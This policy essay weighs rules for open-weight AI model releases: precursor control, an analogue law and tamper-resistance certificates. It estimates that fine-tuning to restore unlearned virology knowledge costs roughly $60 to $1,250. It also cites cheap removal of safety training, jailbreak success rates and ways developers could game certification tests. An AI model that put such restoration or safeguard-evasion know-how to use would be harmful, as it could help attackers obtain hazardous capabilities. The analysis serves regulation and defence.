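Most of the evidence on how easily models regain removed capabilities exists because researchers had the weights. Outsiders can't run the same experiments on a hosted model unless its developer lets them, and AISI notes that some of its own safety research requires access to weights.

Open weights also lower prices, which helps attackers as well as other users. Any company with servers can offer an open model, and competition between them pushes the price towards the cost of computing, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*. AISI put the cost of one long hacking exercise at about $85 with either of two Anthropic models, $46 with Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the DeepSeek model did not get as far.

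Users of open models are also less dependent on a few suppliers. When Anthropic disabled two models worldwide in June 2026, its customers had no copies of them. A hospital or ministry running downloaded weights can't lose them that way. A Just Security article argues that most governments, universities and start-ups will never be able to build a leading model from scratch, so they will adapt open ones to their own languages and laws. Regulators can't recall a downloaded model, which is a safety problem, but it also guarantees that these users can keep it.

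The defensive case for open models is more mixed. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Open Models, Closed Minds* favours a mix of open and proprietary models so that defensive tools spread widely. But an open release reaches attackers and defenders on the same day. Anthropic first gave its Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable model. Small organisations outside such a programme have to wait, and an open model may be the first one they can use.

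Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations defended open models on these grounds in the July 2026 industry letter against broad restrictions. Some of them have a commercial stake, since Nvidia sells the chips that run open models and Microsoft rents out machines to run them on. Anthropic has a stake on the other side because it sells hosted models. It supports open models where the risks are limited but wants mandatory safety tests for sufficiently powerful ones, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026). The law firm finds Anthropic's worries about cyberattacks credible but warns that restrictions may favour large AI companies and won't stop sophisticated attackers.

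Leading American developers want Congress to protect them from antitrust liability when they cooperate against security threats, including the theft and copying of their models. The Manhattan Institute proposes granting this protection if they release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, each after it passes an independent risk evaluation. This would give users an alternative to Chinese models. But the evaluation would work only if evaluators tested what users could turn the model into, and a promised release date would put pressure on evaluators to pass the model.

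### How much does blocking one release achieve?

A regulator deciding whether to block a release should consider its marginal risk, which is the likely harm with the release minus the likely harm without it. If an equally dangerous model is already public, the marginal risk is small. If a foreign developer is about to publish one, blocking the release only delays the harm.

AISI's July 2026 estimate indicates how long that might be, at least for hacking. AISI gave open and closed models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and looked for pairs that performed about equally well. The open model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. In 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

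The simulated networks had no active defenders, and AISI regards them as weaker evidence than the short tasks because there were fewer networks than tasks. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller. The models' safeguards hardly hindered the testing. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, and the testers asked again.

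A rough estimate of what a ban gains is

delay gained ≈ gap between open and closed models − how far the blocked model trails the best closed one

If foreign open models trail the best closed model by four to seven months, blocking an American open model that trails it by three months delays public access to that level of ability by one to four months. Blocking one that trails by eight months gains nothing, because foreign open models have already passed that level. A delay of a few months can still be valuable if defenders use it to repair software.

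Newer results suggest that the gap has not widened much, if at all. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Z.AI's next model, GLM-5.3, can build complete cyberattacks on its own, five months after Anthropic announced the first model with that ability. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.AI. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind.

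These figures cannot be applied to biology. AISI warns against using its tests to draw conclusions about other capabilities, and a developer who filters virology out of the training data could make the gap in biology much wider than the gap in cyber.

Approving releases by marginal risk can also let the total risk build up, because each developer can say that its new model adds only a little to the risk from the last open one. After ten such releases, the total increase may be large. The 2025 control on weights had this weakness, because its threshold rose with every more advanced open model. A regulator could limit the increase by comparing each release with what was public on a fixed date.

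The value of an American ban depends heavily on China, where developers make most of the capable open-weight models, as Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*. According to Lawfare, Z.AI's Zixuan Li has said that Chinese companies need openness to attract users. That need may weaken as the companies become better known. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance openness and control. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for both encouraging open source and keeping AI secure and controllable. If China began holding back its most dangerous models, an American ban could delay the spread of such models by years instead of months.

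## How would each approach handle the same release?

A regulator who concludes that a release would add real risk still has to choose a rule for it. This section applies each approach to the same invented case, using the same numbers, to make them easier to compare.

A developer plans to publish a language model with 100 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens. The model learned hazardous virology in pretraining, and the developer used unlearning to suppress it. Anyone can restore nearly all of that knowledge by fine-tuning the published model on 50 million tokens. The 50 million figure is an assumption and probably overstates how much fine-tuning is needed, since about 30,000 tokens were enough to undo unlearning in Zephyr-7B.

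### What restoration would cost

By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, restoration takes

6 × 100,000,000,000 × 50,000,000 = 3 × 10¹⁹ operations.

An H100 chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would finish the restoration in about 21 hours, which costs around $60 at $3 an hour. Pretraining took 9 × 10²⁴ operations, and the EU threshold for a modifier to become a provider is a third of that. The restoration needs one hundred-thousandth of the threshold. For modifiers who don't know the original figure, the law firm Freshfields puts the substitute threshold for a model without systemic risk at a third of 10²³ operations, which is still about 1,100 times what the restoration needs.

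Now suppose a better safeguard makes restoration take 20 times as many tokens. Glarou and Jaggi measured about that much gain over data filtering alone in their largest model.

| | 50 million tokens | 1 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 6 × 10²⁰ |
| H100-hours | 21 | 417 |
| Cost at $3 an hour | About $60 | $1,250 |
| Cost at the speed of a real attack | About $240 | About $4,850 |
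| Share of the one-third threshold | 1/100,000 | 1/5,000 |

The "real attack" is the one O'Brien and colleagues ran on their own models, scaled up for the number of weights and tokens. Their run used chips only about a quarter as efficiently as the simple estimate assumes.

Rental prices also change. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists an H100 at $2.82 an hour, down from $6.62 in the second half of 2023. At the earlier price, the same 21 hours would have cost about $138.

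The sums assume that every weight is active for every token and that the first attempt works. An attacker who needs 20 attempts pays $1,250 in the cheap case and $25,000 in the expensive one. The weights alone take up 200 gigabytes at two bytes each, and an H100 chip holds 80, so the attacker also has to spread the work over several chips. Some methods reduce this burden by training a small set of extra weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment that used such a method to undo the safety training of Llama 2-Chat, a model with 70 billion weights, for under $200 of computing. The experiment removed refusals but did not restore unlearned knowledge.

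An attacker's data could cost far more than the computing. At the average length of the papers O'Brien and colleagues used, 50 million tokens is about 8,000 papers. If ordinary biology papers are enough, as they were for Zephyr-7B, the data is almost free. If the attacker needs a collection chosen by experts, it might cost $30,000. With computing, the total would be $30,060 for the weaker safeguard and $31,250 for the stronger one, so needing twenty times as many tokens would raise the total by only 4%.

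### Who would each price stop?

Anyone who knows how to fine-tune a large model could afford the $60 it would cost to restore the model. Of the four kinds of user that Tse and colleagues describe, only ordinary users would fail, because they lack the skill. A skilled developer with one eight-chip server would need less than three hours.

At $1,250, the same developer would need a little over two days. This might deter a curious student or hobbyist, especially if the first few attempts failed, but it would not stop a professional team or an organisation with resources like the developer's. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, and that the concern is highly motivated malicious actors. Neither price would stop those actors if they had the skill, and once someone published the result, ordinary users would pay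 nothing for restoration.

### Precursor control

Precursor control would put duties on the suppliers of inputs. The developer would notify a regulator before publishing the weights, cloud companies would check who rents their chips, and hosting platforms would keep records of uploads. Officials could enforce these duties by showing that a supplier failed to give notice, check a customer or keep a record, without having to find a model whose safety measures someone has undone.

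The duty on cloud companies would achieve very little, because restoring the model would be hard to distinguish from ordinary use. A start-up that keeps one eight-chip server busy for 30 days uses 5,760 chip-hours, enough to restore this model about 275 times. Even the $1,250 restoration would take just 7% of those hours. An attacker who still worried about being noticed could rent chips abroad. Controls on data would do no better if ordinary biology papers are enough.

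Notice before publication is more useful, because only one company holds the weights at that point. A regulator could also borrow from chemical law, which requires manufacturers of a listed chemical to report each year on what they make, according to OpenJurist's *21 USC 830*. The closest equivalent of the chemical is the developer's original model, from before unlearning. A thief who copied that model would have the hazardous knowledge without any fine-tuning. An annual report on who holds copies and how the developer protects them would address the risk of theft, which rules about published weights don't cover.

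A fair objection to precursor control is that it would burden many lawful customers to catch a purchase that looks just like theirs. For chips and data, nobody has a good answer to this at $60 or at $1,250. The best reply is to drop the duties on chips and data and keep those on developers and large platforms, which are few enough to supervise. Lawful users would then wait some weeks for a new model and lose some privacy when they share a modified one.

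### An analogue law

An analogue law would restrict the developer's original model and any descendant with a similar capability. The published version would be lawful, however cheaply the capability could be restored, as long as its margin over guessing on a virology test stayed below, say, 80% of the original's. The offence would be to knowingly share a version with the capability restored.

Prosecutors would have to prove that the shared copy descends from the original, that it scores above the limit, and that the defendant knew the relevant facts. This kind of law suits the case because unlearning, unlike data filtering, leaves a restricted original to compare copies with.

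Someone could evade the limit by stopping the restoration at 75% and letting each downloader finish it for well under $60. The upload would then work like a masked precursor. The regulator could train each suspicious upload a little further before testing it, but this would make every test slower and more expensive. People could also restore the model privately, or upload it anonymously to a foreign site.

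Lawful users would lose less than under the other approaches. The knowledge requirement would protect companies that restore the capability by accident, but a careful company would still want to test its version before sharing it.

The hardest criticism to answer is that the law acts too late. By the time prosecutors have proved their case, thousands of people may have the restored copy. Supporters can reply that most of those people could not have restored the model themselves, so deterring the few who can restore and publish it would keep it from many others. This is a good argument about casual misuse, but a group planning an attack would not need to publish the model it restored.

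### A tamper-resistance requirement

A tamper-resistance requirement places the duty on the developer before release. Suppose the regulator requires a certificate that competent testers with $20,000 failed to restore the capability. The model fails that test whether restoring the capability costs $60, $1,250 or $4,850, the last of which is an estimate based on the speed of a real attack.

Restoration would have to take 16 billion tokens, 320 times the original figure, for computing alone to cost $20,000. The attack by O'Brien and colleagues, one of the longest that researchers have described in detail, used 305 million. The developer would have a better chance of reaching $20,000 by making the attacker pay for data, which means filtering virology out before pretraining so that training on harmless papers no longer restores the knowledge.

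A developer could try to pass the test by tuning its safeguard to the expected attacks, hiring weak testers or falsely claiming to have filtered the data. Casper and colleagues describe cryptographic methods that let a developer prove a model went through a particular training process. These might expose a false claim about filtering, but they would not show how well the filtering works. A developer could also avoid the test by publishing from a country without the rule.

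If the model fails, lawful users lose the open release. If the developer filters the training data and the model passes, vaccine researchers get a model that knows little virology. The researchers can put the relevant papers in the prompt, but so can an attacker. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers of hosted models could let only trusted users connect a filtered model to hazardous documents. A developer can't enforce that restriction once the weights are public.

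Opponents would say that a test this hard amounts to a ban, and for this model as it stands, they would be right. Supporters can answer that the test applies only to a few severe capabilities, and that a developer whose model fails can still offer it as a hosted service or improve the safeguard.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) objects that restricting open release leaves hosted models exposed to the same kind of attack. It cites an experiment in which fine-tuning a model on ten examples through OpenAI's service, for less than $0.20, compromised its safety training. But the company that runs such a service can still respond to an attack. The experiment is a good reason to test fine-tuning services as well as open-weight models.

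| | Precursor control | Analogue law | Tamper-resistance requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has a duty | The developer, cloud companies and platforms | Anyone who shares a restored copy | The developer |
| When it applies | Whenever someone supplies an input, including at release | After restoration | Before release |
| What someone must prove | Officials: a supplier skipped a notice, check or record | Prosecutors: descent, capability and knowledge | The developer: competent testers failed within the budget |
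| Restoration at $60 | Looks like ordinary fine-tuning | Sharing the result is illegal | The model fails |
| Restoration at $1,250 | Still looks ordinary | Sharing the result is illegal | The model fails |
| Likely evasion | Renting abroad, using private machines | Private use, anonymous uploads, partly restored copies | Weak testers, safeguards tuned to the test, release from another country |
| What lawful users lose | Some time and privacy | Little, apart from the cost of testing versions they share | The open release, or the model's knowledge of virology |

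### Lighter control for models that resist tampering

Drug law often combines these approaches by relaxing controls on products that people can't easily misuse. For example, the annual reporting duty for listed chemicals doesn't apply to the manufacture of certain exempt medicines. Exempting a chemical mixture removes routine paperwork, but according to eCFR's *§ 1310.12 Exempt chemical mixtures*, it doesn't affect criminal liability for illegally possessing or distributing the listed chemicals in the mixture.

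A regulator could treat models the same way. A developer with a certificate would notify the regulator and publish the weights. A developer without one could host the model or give the weights to vetted users who agree not to pass them on. Sharing a restored copy would be illegal in either case.

If the standard copied the strict test for cold tablets, which requires that nobody can use them to make drugs illicitly, no capable open-weight model could meet it. The looser test for chemical mixtures, which requires only that nobody can easily use them that way, is more realistic, and the $20,000 budget would give "easily" a definite meaning.

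Most models should not need an application. The DEA's 2003 rule set concentration limits, but it also exempted unaltered harvested plant material at any concentration because the agency believed that nobody diverted it. A regulator could similarly exempt whole categories of models, such as those too weak to help with virology even after hostile fine-tuning.

The developer in this case would have to apply and would get no certificate at either price. Vetted researchers could still use the model while the developer trained a filtered version. The exemption could also be partial, since the DEA can exempt a mixture from only part of the law. For instance, a regulator might let a developer whose model narrowly failed give the weights to a wider group of institutions.

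Tamper resistance and an analogue law also strengthen each other. A better safeguard reduces the number of people who can restore the model, and the threat of prosecution makes each of them less likely to publish the result. Suppose 1,000 people could restore it and each independently has a 0.1% chance of doing so and sharing the copy. These invented numbers give the following chances that at least one person publishes it:

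| | No analogue law: 0.1% each | Analogue law halves the chance: 0.05% each |
|---|---|---|
| Weak safeguard: 1,000 people able | 63% | 39% |
| Strong safeguard: 200 people able | 18% | 10% |

Checks on chip rental would add much less. Even a restoration using $20,000 of computing would take about 6,700 chip-hours, not much more than the start-up with one server uses in a month.

The weakness of this combination is how much it depends on the certificate. Developers would look for lenient testers, and one mistaken approval could let a developer release a dangerous model under the lightest rules. The regulator can reduce this risk by choosing the testers itself. It should also require developers to give notice of every capable model, certified or not, so that it can order another test before publication.

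### When a certificate proves wrong after release

Suppose the developer filters its data, earns a certificate at $20,000 and publishes the weights. Four months later, a researcher posts a method that restores the capability for $60.

Drug law has a procedure for a similar failure. Some medicines containing listed chemicals are exempt from the chemical controls, but under OpenJurist's *21 USC 814*, the Attorney General must end the exemption for any medicine that people are diverting to obtain those chemicals for making drugs. The order must be as narrow as the evidence allows, unless the diversion seems likely to spread to other products. A manufacturer can regain the exemption by showing that it makes and distributes its product in a way that prevents diversion. If it applies within 60 days, its sales usually stay free of the controls until the decision, and for 60 days after a refusal.

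eCFR's *§ 1310.13 Exemption of chemical mixtures; application* gives interested parties 60 days to object when the DEA withdraws a chemical mixture's exemption. The agency can suspend the withdrawal order while it considers serious objections.

These delays are tolerable for medicines, because the controls will eventually apply to new stock. For a published model, a delay lets more people download copies. The regulator should therefore be able to suspend a certificate immediately and hear the developer's appeal afterwards. It should also check other models that use the same safeguard, since an attack that works on one will often work on the others.

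A suspension would still have practical effects, because large platforms and cloud companies could stop supplying the model. The developer could publish a repaired version, but attackers would keep the old one, and Tse and colleagues point out that such updates work only if the people building on the model choose to adopt them.

Lawful users who already have copies need protection too. A hospital that downloaded a certified model in good faith should be able to keep using it, as long as the hospital doesn't share it. Making possession illegal overnight would disrupt the hospital's work and do little about people who had already hidden their copies.

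The developer's liability should depend on what it knew. If it concealed a successful attack from the testers, it should face the penalties for an uncertified release. If the attack was new to everyone, heavy penalties would discourage developers from seeking certificates and from reporting failures. Requiring developers to report any successful attack quickly and help the regulator assess it would be more useful.

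Tse and colleagues say that when a released model turns out to be unacceptably dangerous, mitigation must shift from the model to the wider ecosystem. They mention, for example, mandatory checks by companies that sell synthetic DNA. Someone with a restored virology model still needs physical materials to make a virus, so these checks would be precursor control in its original form, applied to goods that people can't copy like files.

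It is much better to discover the failure before the weights are published. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages, first to vetted security partners, then as a hosted service and only later as open weights. A regulator could require similar stages and offer a prize to anyone who breaks the safeguard during them. Casper and colleagues describe another possible stage in which users run most of the model themselves while the developer keeps some layers on its own servers. They warn that attackers can easily reconstruct small missing portions, at least in small models. An attack found at any of these stages would delay the developer, but the regulator could still prevent the release of the full weights.

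A certificate can also become wrong without any new discovery, because computing gets cheaper. At late-2023 prices, $20,000 paid for about 3,000 hours on an H100, and at $2.82 an hour it pays for about 7,100. The regulator should therefore state the computing budget in operations as well as dollars. It should also require a margin above the budget of the attacker it has in mind, because it can't take back a wrongly approved model, while a wrongly refused developer can apply again.

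Finally, the regulator has to decide how to announce the failure. Platforms and users need a warning, but attackers could also learn from a public notice which model to download. The regulator could name the model publicly and share details of the method only with those who need them. In this case the researcher has already posted the method, so secrecy would mainly keep lawful users from learning about the danger.
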